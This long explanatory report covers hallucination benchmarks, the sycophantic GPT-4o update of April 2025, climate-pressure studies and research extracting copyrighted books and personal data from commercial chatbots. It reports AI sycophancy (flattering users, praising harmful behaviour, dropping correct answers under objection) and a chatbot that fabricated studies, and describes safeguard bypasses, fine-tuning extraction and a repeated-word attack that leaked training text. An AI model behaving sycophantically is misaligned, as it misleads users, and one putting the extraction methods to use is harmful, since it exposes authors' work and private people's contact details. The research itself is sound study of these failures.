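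Larger size and specialist training did not reliably reduce hallucination. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model invented meanings for 50.9% of the terms, nearly twice the rate of the 8-billion-parameter model. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, hallucinated on 47.2% of invented medical terms, compared with 90.1% for the general model. However, SaulLM, a legal model built on Mistral 7B, hallucinated on 89.7% of invented legal terms, compared with 63.8% for Mistral itself.

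### How far invented concepts can be trusted

A concept missing from 3.4 billion documents could still exist. Jung and Gonen checked a subset and found that a web search flagged 4.6% of the concepts as real, and 6.9% had a spelling variant in the documents. Removing these concepts did not change the findings. Human raters also judged the invented names less specific than real ones, so some questions may have been vaguer than questions about real events.

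Abstention can be indiscriminate. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common real ones. An evaluation therefore needs real concepts as a control, for the same reason that a hallucination rate must be read with accuracy.

A model that abstains from answering can still give false information in its reply. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false information about related subjects in 11 of them. Qwen 3 8B, for example, correctly said that it knew of no "Delta Air train crash", but then falsely described a plane grounded by a train derailment near Atlanta.

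Results for invented concepts, such as entermolecule chemistry, may predict how models respond to questions about obscure real subjects. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates in 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset. The rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with those for rare real concepts, but at only 0.31 with those for common ones. This agrees with the theorem's emphasis on facts that seldom appear in training, though the study measured abstention rather than the error rate in the theorem's formula.

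The 23 models did not include Gemini 4 or any version of Claude, so the rates are not direct evidence about the leaders on AA-Omniscience. Jung and Gonen also noticed that chatbots with web search often abstained correctly, probably because a search for an invented concept finds nothing. They expect web search to help less with rare subjects that return a few results. Some hospitals and other organisations cannot allow searches for privacy reasons.

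### Chatbots as people use them

A deployed chatbot's answers can change from one day to the next. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, is the first report from a benchmark designed to track this. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a trial the charity ran earlier that year, in which chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims.

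For ten weeks, Full Fact's staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day. Disrupts' trade article *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* gives the number of chatbots as five. For the first report, the staff marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand against their own reference answers. The subjects ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The staff assessed whether the answers were factually correct, open about sources and uncertainty, up to date, consistent over time, and balanced in their treatment of democratic questions.

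Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. The recurring faults were less dramatic than invented court cases. Chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout the country. In a few cases a chatbot contradicted its earlier answers, and one abandoned a coherent answer. Asking each question only once would have missed these changes. The test can reveal kinds of failure, but 22 questions are too few to give a precise error rate for chatbots in general.

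A larger American test does give error rates. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) examined 151,872 answers from seven AI services about 63 closely fought races in the 2026 midterm elections. In the October results for questions about how to vote, 13.9% of answers were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. NPR published these results, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises them.

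Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that the ordinary web version gave similar results.

Claude's poor result here is compatible with a Claude model leading AA-Omniscience. Voting rules change after a model's training ends, so a model that is very accurate on settled facts can still give last year's deadline. The percentages also have different denominators, since the 13.9% is a share of all answers to the voting questions, while AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. For Fable 5.2, the comparable figure would be the estimated 12% of all questions that it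 answered wrongly, not the 57%.

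## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes sycophantic models as tailoring their answers to look better to the people judging them, without improving the answers.

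OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong: *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on 29 April, and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. According to the longer account, as well as flattering users, the update validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

### What changed in training

The last stage of GPT-4o's training, reinforcement learning, adjusted the model towards replies that scored highly. The score combined reward signals for whether a reply was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked it.

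The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable reply. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of the user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

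An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks about a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the total scores are

honest: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

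The flattering reply scores higher than the honest one once *w*, the weight on approval, is above one third. Suppose that three separate changes each move 15% of the total weight from the main signal to approval. With one or two of these changes, *w* is at most 0.30 and the honest reply still scores higher. With all three, *w* is 0.45 and the flattering reply scores 0.735 against 0.665. A developer who tested each change separately would see the honest reply score higher in every test and find nothing wrong.

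The real update was more complicated because it also involved memory and fresher data, which are not reward signals. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it generally did so. The company did not measure how much each change contributed.

### Why OpenAI released it

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests. Automated evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users and on some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on real users, a small group tried the new model and seemed to like it.

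Expert testers also talked to the model in sessions OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI had not made its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, part of that process.

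The company therefore had to weigh a few testers' unease against good scores and happy users. It released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings produces more of it, and a test that counts those ratings then records an improvement. The expert testers applied a different standard, so their complaint, though vague, deserved more weight than it got.

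### The withdrawal

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. It monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, the company tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

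OpenAI then promised several changes to its process:

- Problems such as hallucination, deception and unsuitable personality could block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good.
- Sycophancy evaluations would become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing would carry more weight, and some updates would go first to volunteers.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

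OpenAI also said in its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it was revising how it used feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This might help if users tire of flattery or come to regret the advice, but not if they remain happily misinformed, so the sycophancy evaluations are the more important change.

### Misleading without a false sentence

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a conversation reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for encouragement. ChatGPT replied with poetic lines celebrating the harmful behaviour. The lines made no factual claims, so a fact-checker would find little to correct.

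The reply was still misleading, because it presented something dangerous as admirable. To count this as a behavioural vulnerability, a tester needs a way to judge a reply incorrect without finding a false sentence in it. One option is to compare the reply with what the same model tells somebody who has no stake in the answer. If a model gives a business plan four out of ten when the user presents it as a stranger's, and eight when the user claims to have written it, the difference measures the flattery, even though neither mark is provably false.

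Factual questions make the comparison easier, because the tester also knows the right answer. A model that invents a birthday usually lacks the fact, whereas a sycophantic model may give the right answer and then drop it when the user disagrees. A benchmark with only one neutrally worded prompt per question cannot detect this switch.

### Counting abandoned answers

A test for sycophancy involves asking a model the same question in three ways: neutrally, with the user's mistaken opinion attached, and neutrally with an objection after the model answers. The main score is how often the model abandons an answer it got right when asked neutrally.

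In this invented example, a tester asks a model 200 questions and it gets 180 right. The tester then repeats those 180 questions under each condition. The neutral repeat controls for answers that change by chance.

| Condition | Still right, out of 180 | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Asked neutrally again | 171 | 5% |
| User's wrong opinion attached | 153 | 15% |
| User objects to the answer | 126 | 30% |

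The objection accounts for roughly 25 of the 30 percentage points in the last row, and ordinary variation for the other five.

The tester should also object to the 20 answers that were wrong at the start. If the model corrects 12 of them, its overall accuracy after objections is (126 + 12)/200, or 69%. This 21-point drop from the original 90% partly hides the fact that the model abandoned 30% of its correct answers. The test needs to report both the share of correct answers abandoned and the share of wrong answers corrected, because a model that never admits a mistake would get a perfect score on the first measure alone.

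A model should not ignore objections altogether, because users are sometimes right. Let *p* be the chance that the model's answer is right before the user reacts, *a* the share of right answers to which users object, and *b* the share of wrong ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer is right is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If *p* is 90%, *a* is 20% and *b* is 60%, the result is 75%, so the model should be less confident but keep its answer. If *p* is 99%, as for a well-established scientific fact, the result is still 97%. An objection alone would justify abandoning an answer with a *p* of 90% only if users objected to wrong answers more than nine times as often as to right ones.

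### Fifteen models and a user who disagrees

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a study of this kind, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN News article, describes how the researchers took questions that 15 models had answered correctly and disputed the answers in stages. They first simply disagreed, then claimed to be experts, and finally presented fabricated evidence.

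Under sustained pressure, every model gave up some correct answers, and some endorsed false claims, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Accuracy across the 15 models fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026), so the models still kept many of their correct answers.

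The study's most quoted figure, eight in ten, is the share of abandoned answers that the models gave up at the first objection. Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, wrongly presents it as the share of systems that changed their responses when users mildly disagreed or made false claims. The share of all correct answers lost at the first objection must be much smaller.

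That share can be estimated. Kitson reports that the models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly. If the drop of 31 to 35 points starts from there, the models abandoned 34–39% of their correct answers. A single objection would have caused eight-tenths of that loss, or about 27–31% of their correct answers.

The first objection provides the best evidence of sycophancy because plain disagreement gives the model almost nothing new to consider. The formula above suggests that this should rarely overturn an established fact, yet about four in five reversals came at this stage. A model that changes its answer after seeing fabricated evidence may simply have believed the evidence, which is a different weakness, but that cannot explain most of the reversals.

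The cause is less certain. Leona Verdadero, UNESCO's lead author, called the behaviour a design flaw and said that models "are incentivised to agree with their user". That fits OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update, but the climate test measured only the models' behaviour. To show that training on approval caused it, researchers would need to compare models trained with and without such training.

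The pressure test was one part of a larger study. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that it covered up to 33 models, nine datasets, 13 languages and 656 questions about climate policy. The other results concern knowledge and reasoning:

| Task, without pressure from the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Textbook climate questions, best models | 88–96% |
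| Does this evidence support or contradict a claim? Strongest models | 71–77% |
| Do two policies together achieve more, less or the same as their separate effects? Average | 33.8% |
| Language comparison, English | 88.6% |
| Language comparison, Hindi and Bengali | 83.6% |
| Language comparison, Urdu | 81.4% |
| Language comparison, Swahili | 78.3% |

The policy questions had three possible answers, so guessing would score 33.3%. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, notes that only five models took the language test. These figures show that the models did worse under pressure on the kind of question they otherwise answered best, but they don't measure sycophancy.

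### Opinions from earlier in the conversation

Users can influence a chatbot's answers without disputing them. An investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, reported by The Nerve, found that chatbots' answers about climate change varied with the information they had about the user. People who had expressed doubts about vaccines and Covid-19 received climate denial content. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called people attending the UN climate conferences "globalist parasites" and made up entire studies.

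A test that puts an opinion only in the question would miss this. The tester also has to keep the question the same while changing the earlier conversation or the stored information about the user. This matters more for a chatbot with memory, because an opinion stated in one conversation can affect answers in another.

### Why user ratings are a poor standard

OpenAI's training and A/B tests both relied on users to recognise a better answer. Several recent experiments suggest that people often judge an answer partly by how it is expressed.

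Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that a conversational style makes people more likely to trust a chatbot's misinformation, even when the information is "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People tend to assume that machines lack intuition and human judgement, and a more personable chatbot weakened that assumption. Tools for verifying the answers made users more sceptical.

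Such tools only help people who use them. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave people a chatbot for finding information, along with ways to check its answers. Some participants always checked and others never did, and the difference came from the users. A warm tone made people more likely to agree with the chatbot's incorrect answers. A thumbs-up from someone who has not checked an answer shows that they liked it, but is weak evidence that it was correct.

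Users can even give higher ratings to the less accurate chatbot. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Both versions substantially changed people's beliefs. The version promoting the conspiracy was rated as more informative and more collaborative than the debunking version, and the participants who talked to it reported greater trust in AI.

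A developer who used those ratings as a reward signal would train the model towards the misleading version. The participants had no fixed opinion for the model to flatter, so ratings can be a problem even when users aren't rewarding agreement. Costello and colleagues also found that telling the model to provide only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and that later corrections reversed the effect on people's beliefs. Both remedies require a standard of accuracy that doesn't come from users' ratings.

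## Books extracted from commercial language models

Testers have a firmer standard for leaked books than for sycophancy, because they can check whether the output matches the published text rather than having to decide what an honest reply would have been. The hard parts are getting a model to produce the text and showing that a match is too long to be a coincidence.

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They recovered nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude, but little or nothing in most of their other attempts. Such results interest lawyers because judges in two American copyright cases noted a lack of evidence that models reproduce the plaintiffs' books.

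### Two ways to measure extraction

The standard test uses a 100-token passage known to be in the training data. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens and counts a success if it produces the next 50 exactly. Fifty tokens is about 38 English words.

With greedy decoding, this test gives only a yes or a no, so it can miss a passage that the model would sometimes produce with random sampling. For example, if 48 of the 50 tokens have a probability of 0.99 each, and the other two have a probability of 0.4 each, greedy decoding fails when another token has a probability of 0.5 in those two places. Random sampling would still produce the exact passage with a probability of 0.99⁴⁸ × 0.4², or about one time in ten.

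A probabilistic test therefore records the probability *p* of the whole passage. If *p* is 0.001, the passage appears once in 1,000 attempts on average, but by the formula given earlier, the chance of seeing it at least once in those attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 attempts. Someone with the model's weights can calculate *p* directly from the token probabilities.

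Both tests usually require 50 matching tokens to rule out coincidences. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, the study of OLMo 2 32B described earlier, coincidental matches nearly disappeared when the required length rose from 10 tokens to 50.

### Whole books from open models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) applied the probabilistic test to 50 books and 17 open-weight models. Some of the models had memorised entire books almost word for word. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a short opening passage from the first Harry Potter book, it wrote the whole book, more than 300 pages, with only small errors.

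They used beam search, a decoding procedure that keeps several possible continuations at once and drops the less probable ones. It can recover from a wrong choice that greedy decoding would be stuck with, and it gives the same output every time.

Companies that sell access to a model rarely let customers choose the decoding procedure or see the probabilities it assigns to tokens. They also train their chatbots to answer people rather than complete fragments, so a 50-token prefix alone seldom gets a chatbot to continue the text. Filters may also block copyrighted text. Ahmed and colleagues therefore needed a method that worked through the ordinary interface.

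### Asking for the next passage

Their procedure had two phases. In the first, they gave the model the first part of a book's opening sentence or two and asked it to continue the text verbatim. They went on to the second phase only if an unbroken match covered at least 60% of the rest of that passage.

In the second phase, the researchers repeatedly asked the model to continue until it refused, it indicated that the book had ended, or they reached a fixed number of requests. A server error could also end a run early. The researchers supplied only the book's opening words, so any later text from the book had to come from the model.

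Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request, but the researchers had to bypass safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. A filter against reciting copyrighted work did interrupt some early Gemini runs before the researchers settled on their final settings.

### Counting near-verbatim text

A single altered comma would make a whole novel fail an exact-match test, so Ahmed and colleagues measured near-verbatim recall, the share of the book that the model reproduced in long, almost exact passages.

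They first removed differences in capitals, quotation marks and dashes, and looked for runs of identical words that came in the same order in the book and the output. They joined runs separated by no more than two words and discarded any result shorter than 20 words. Then they joined the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discarded everything shorter than 100. If *m* is the number of matching words left and |*B*| is the length of the book in words,

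near-verbatim recall = *m* / |*B*|

Words in the gaps do not count towards *m*. In one passage of *Frankenstein*, for example, small differences in formatting split 150 words into six runs, which together contributed 141 words. The measure also excludes text that the model reproduces out of order, and it excludes a 90-word passage even if the model reproduces it perfectly.

The researchers chose this strict rule because the companies do not publish their training data. They had to infer from the match alone that the model was trained on the text, which is only safe if nothing else could plausibly explain the match.

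### The first Harry Potter book

| Model | How it was asked | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage, in words | Requests to continue | Cost of second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Safeguards bypassed | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Plain request | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | Plain request | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Safeguards bypassed | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |

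A more detailed table in the paper's appendix gives slightly lower figures for the same book: 92.3%, 74.0%, 69.0% and 3.9%.

GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so its 4.0% figure partly reflects that refusal. The researchers recovered more from it in a separate, more laborious experiment that restarted the extraction at the beginning of each chapter.

The table does not rank the models by how much they have memorised, because Ahmed and colleagues chose different settings for each model and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. For Gemini, they tried nine combinations of two settings on this book and kept the best. They explicitly do not claim that one model is safer than another.

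### Most attempts recovered little

Eleven of the thirteen books were still in copyright in the United States. The table gives near-verbatim recall for ten of the thirteen, with a dash where the first phase failed.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *1984* | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
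| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | – |
| *The Duchess War* | – | – | – | – |

The researchers tested 44 combinations of model and copyrighted book, including those with the first Harry Potter book. They recovered 10% of the book or less in 36 of them, and six of the other eight involved Claude. Claude also reproduced more than 94% of each of the two public-domain books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*.

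Even these low figures probably overstate what the procedure would recover from an ordinary book, because Ahmed and colleagues mostly picked titles that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised heavily. Still, a small share of a long novel can be a lot of text. Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700 words.

The researchers told the four companies about their results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. At the end of that period, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Newer models have since appeared, and the experiment doesn't show how much of a book they would reproduce.

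### Checking for false positives

As a negative control for false positives (matches wrongly attributed to memorisation), Ahmed and colleagues ran their procedure on *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. The procedure's first phase failed on every model, as expected.

This evidence is reassuring but limited. It comes from only one book, and because the second phase never ran, the recall measure was not tested on a long output.

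The failed extractions partly make up for this, because they indicate that a model can write at length about the same story without producing 100-word matches by accident. Grok 3 wrote 26,454 words when asked to continue *Beloved* and 25,965 for *The Da Vinci Code*, but neither output had a passage close enough to the book to count as a match. GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* kept the characters and events of the opening scene, but only 226 of its 4,219 words counted as matches.

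### Recovering books by fine-tuning

A dispute over a later study centres on a much lower threshold. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reported that fine-tuning made commercial models reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books.

The researchers divided books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one in about half as many words. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn such summaries back into the original text. They tested the models on summaries of 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data. For 30 of these books, they fine-tuned the models on the same author's other works. For the other 51, by 32 authors, they used only Haruki Murakami's novels.

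Each model wrote 100 versions of every excerpt. A program compared each version with the whole book and marked every run of at least five matching words, after removing stretches of five or more words that also appeared in the prompt. Book memorisation coverage is the share of the book's words that the program marked at least once.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.4%. After fine-tuning, the three models averaged 35.2% when the training data came from the same author as the test book and 48.5% when it came from Murakami. The highest coverage was GPT-4o's 91.9% for Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. The models also reproduced long passages in a single output, including 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games*.

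In September 2026 one of Ahmed's co-authors published a critique, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026). Cooper accepts the long passages as real extraction and finds it plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorised text. But Cooper objects to the coverage figures because they rest on short matches, prompts that may give away the text, and no suitable negative control. Cooper helped to devise the rival measures and so has a stake in the argument, but readers can check much of the criticism against Liu and colleagues' own data.

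### Five words or thirty-seven

Five matching words are far fewer than the usual 50 tokens, which Cooper puts at about 37 words. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" might come from a particular novel, but a model could also write it without having been trained on that novel.

Repeated sampling helps testers find weakly memorised passages, but it also makes coincidental matches more common. If a five-word phrase has a 1% chance of appearing in one version of an excerpt, its chance of appearing in at least one of 100 versions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

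Coverage of Zadie Smith's *On Beauty* was 25–28% on all three models, yet the longest match from any of them in a single version of an excerpt was 19 words. Cooper counted 24 combinations of book and model with coverage of 20–51% but no such match longer than 20 words.

Cooper also complained that the paper did not say how long the matches were. Its current version does. For every covered word, Liu and colleagues found the longest match that included it:

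| Longest match that includes the word | Fine-tuned on the same author | Fine-tuned on Murakami |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 89.8% | 76.6% |
| 10–19 words | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| 20–49 words | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| 50 words or more | 1.7% | 5.6% |

Multiplying these shares by the average coverage gives a rough estimate of the coverage that would remain under a stricter threshold. With a minimum of 50 words, coverage would fall from 35.2% to about 0.6% of a book for models fine-tuned on the same author, and from 48.5% to about 2.7% for those fine-tuned on Murakami. With a minimum of 20 words, the figures would be about 1.2% and 5.7%. The usual standard of 37 words would give figures between these.

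Even when only matches of at least 50 words are counted, GPT-4o's output covered 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*, and Gemini's covered 41.6% of Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*. The claim that a fine-tuned model can reproduce most of a book is therefore well supported for *Coraline*, but the averages do not support it for a typical book.

### Words already in the prompt

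A summary gives the model the names, the events and their order, and some of the book's phrases. Cooper illustrates the risk with an invented *Lord of the Rings* story. The prompt says that Frodo and his companion Sam decide "to go down to the marsh". The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which happens to match the book's wording.

The program would count all eight words as memorised. It removes only stretches of at least five words that also appear in the prompt, and the longest shared stretch here, "down to the marsh", has four. A capable model could have written the sentence just by following the summary.

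Liu and colleagues tested whether the summaries explain their results. Across 73,170 pairs of excerpt and model, they correlated the length of the longest match the model produced with four measures of how closely the summary resembled the excerpt. All the correlations were between −0.04 and 0.09, so closer summaries did not lead to noticeably longer matches. But the test used only the longest match for each excerpt, and Cooper's objection is mainly about the many short matches.

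Cases in which a model reproduced the wrong part of the book are better evidence that the wording did not leak from the summaries. Given a summary of one discussion of dignity in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote a long passage almost verbatim from a different excerpt on the same theme. The summary could not have supplied that wording. Among matches longer than 20 words, 39.9% of GPT-4o's came from an excerpt other than the one it was asked for, as did 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's. This is again evidence that the longer matches did not come from the summaries, but the five-word matches remain in doubt.

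### The control that is missing

Cooper argues that the researchers should have run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training data ended. Any coverage of those books would measure the false positives from coincidence and from the prompts together.

Liu and colleagues also ran controls with unrelated books. On average, 0.9% of one book's words fell in five-word matches with another book. The average rose to 11.1% when they compared a book with the fine-tuned models' output for an unrelated book. This second figure is a useful estimate of how often a model's ordinary prose matches a novel by chance, but it leaves out leakage from the prompt because the summaries described a different book.

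Another control changed the fine-tuning data. The researchers trained the models on machine-written stories instead of novels and tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Fine-tuning data | Coverage | Longest match in one output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 18 words |
| Machine-written stories | 19.4% | 18 words |
| Murakami's novels | 72.3% | 425 words |

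Coverage tripled after training on the machine-written stories, while the longest match stayed the same, which suggests that coverage can rise without better recall of the book. Cooper points out that 19.4% cannot be treated as negligible in a control if it is treated as a fifth of a book in the main results.

The jump to 425 words after training on Murakami is much harder to explain away. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels had a similar effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that training on text the model has seen before reactivates its memory of other books. Cooper suggests that literary training might also make a model better at turning summaries into prose that resembles real novels, which would raise the number of short matches without memorisation.

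A simple calculation shows why the missing control matters. Let *c* be the measured coverage and *f* the share of unmemorised words that the program marks by mistake. If the program marks every memorised word, the share of the book that the model has really memorised is

(*c* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

With *c* at 48.5%, the average for models fine-tuned on Murakami, the result is 42% if *f* is 11.1% and 36% if *f* is 19.4%. If prompts and coincidences together raised *f* to 40%, the result would be 14%. No experiment has measured *f* for this procedure, so nobody knows which result is closest to the truth.

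However, coverage was higher for books with more ratings on the website Goodreads, with a rank correlation of 0.70, and the three models' scores for the same books correlated at 0.90 or above with one another, so the figures are not pure noise. Memorisation would produce this pattern because popular books appear more often in training data. Popular novels might also contain more predictable prose, and only a proper control could rule out that explanation.

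### Hidden by training, not removed

Both studies suggest that a chatbot can hold far more of a book than it will normally reproduce. Liu and colleagues could test this directly on Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta has released both the base model and the version trained as an assistant. The base model reached 92.0% coverage and reproduced up to 2,680 consecutive words. The assistant's coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%. Fine-tuning the assistant on Murakami raised its coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%. These percentages have the same weakness as the others, but coincidence cannot explain a match of 2,680 words.

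Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both studies tested, shows a similar pattern. Ahmed and colleagues recovered only 355 words of *A Game of Thrones* from it. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it, it produced 789 separate matches of more than 20 words from the novel, the longest being 109 words.

Fine-tuning also changes the model, so these results do not show what an ordinary chatbot user could obtain. They matter more to a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, since a customer might fine-tune one for an innocent purpose such as building a writing assistant.

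Liu and colleagues also asked whether the models had learned the text from complete copies of the books or from quotations on the web. They searched for the 50 longest matches for each book in two collections of web text totalling more than eight trillion tokens. They couldn't find 61% of the matches word for word, but this fell to 26% when they ignored capitals and punctuation, so many of the missing matches differed from the web text only in details such as the shape of quotation marks. All but one of the 81 books appear in Books3 or Library Genesis, two collections of pirated books. This is good circumstantial evidence that the models trained on complete copies, but it doesn't identify the source of any particular passage.

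### What a copy costs

Liu and colleagues argue that text extracted in this way could substitute for the original book, and ask why anyone would then respect a paywall. Cooper replies that their method is expensive and its output is little use to readers. The experiments generated more than 24,000 books' worth of text. Cooper estimates that GPT-4o's share alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 for each of the 81 books.

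This produces many drafts with fragments of the book scattered through them. Writing the summaries, picking out the fragments and putting them in order all require a copy of the book.

These objections are weaker against Ahmed and colleagues' procedure, which needs only a book's opening words and produces long stretches of its text in the right order. Extracting the first Harry Potter book from Claude cost about $120, far more than buying it, but Gemini reproduced about three-quarters of the same book for $2.44 in response to a plain request.

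## Personal data recovered from ChatGPT in 2023

Developers train language models on web text that includes private people's contact details. In 2023 a team from Google DeepMind and several universities got ChatGPT to output some of these details. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team spent $200 on queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text. One output contained a real person's email signature, with their contact details.

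Researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word over and over, which eventually made it stop answering like a chatbot and sometimes produce text from its training data.

ChatGPT had looked unusually safe when tested with earlier methods. When the researchers asked it to continue random fragments of text, only 0.02% of the tokens it wrote were part of a 50-token match with text from the web. The rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model with less chatbot training, was 0.85%. The new prompt raised ChatGPT's rate about 150-fold.

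The recovered passages included paragraphs from novels, whole poems, computer code and a bitcoin address. The longest, a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000 characters long. Over 93% of the passages appeared only once in the output, which suggests that many others had not yet appeared. Using counts like these and a statistical method called Good–Turing estimation, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT had memorised at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences. They thought this estimate was far too low, because the method had badly underestimated memorisation in an open model until they had collected much more output.

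### Matching the output against the web

OpenAI had not published its training data, so the researchers combined four public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte dataset. They built a sorted index of the dataset so they could look up any string quickly. The work took three weeks on one large machine.

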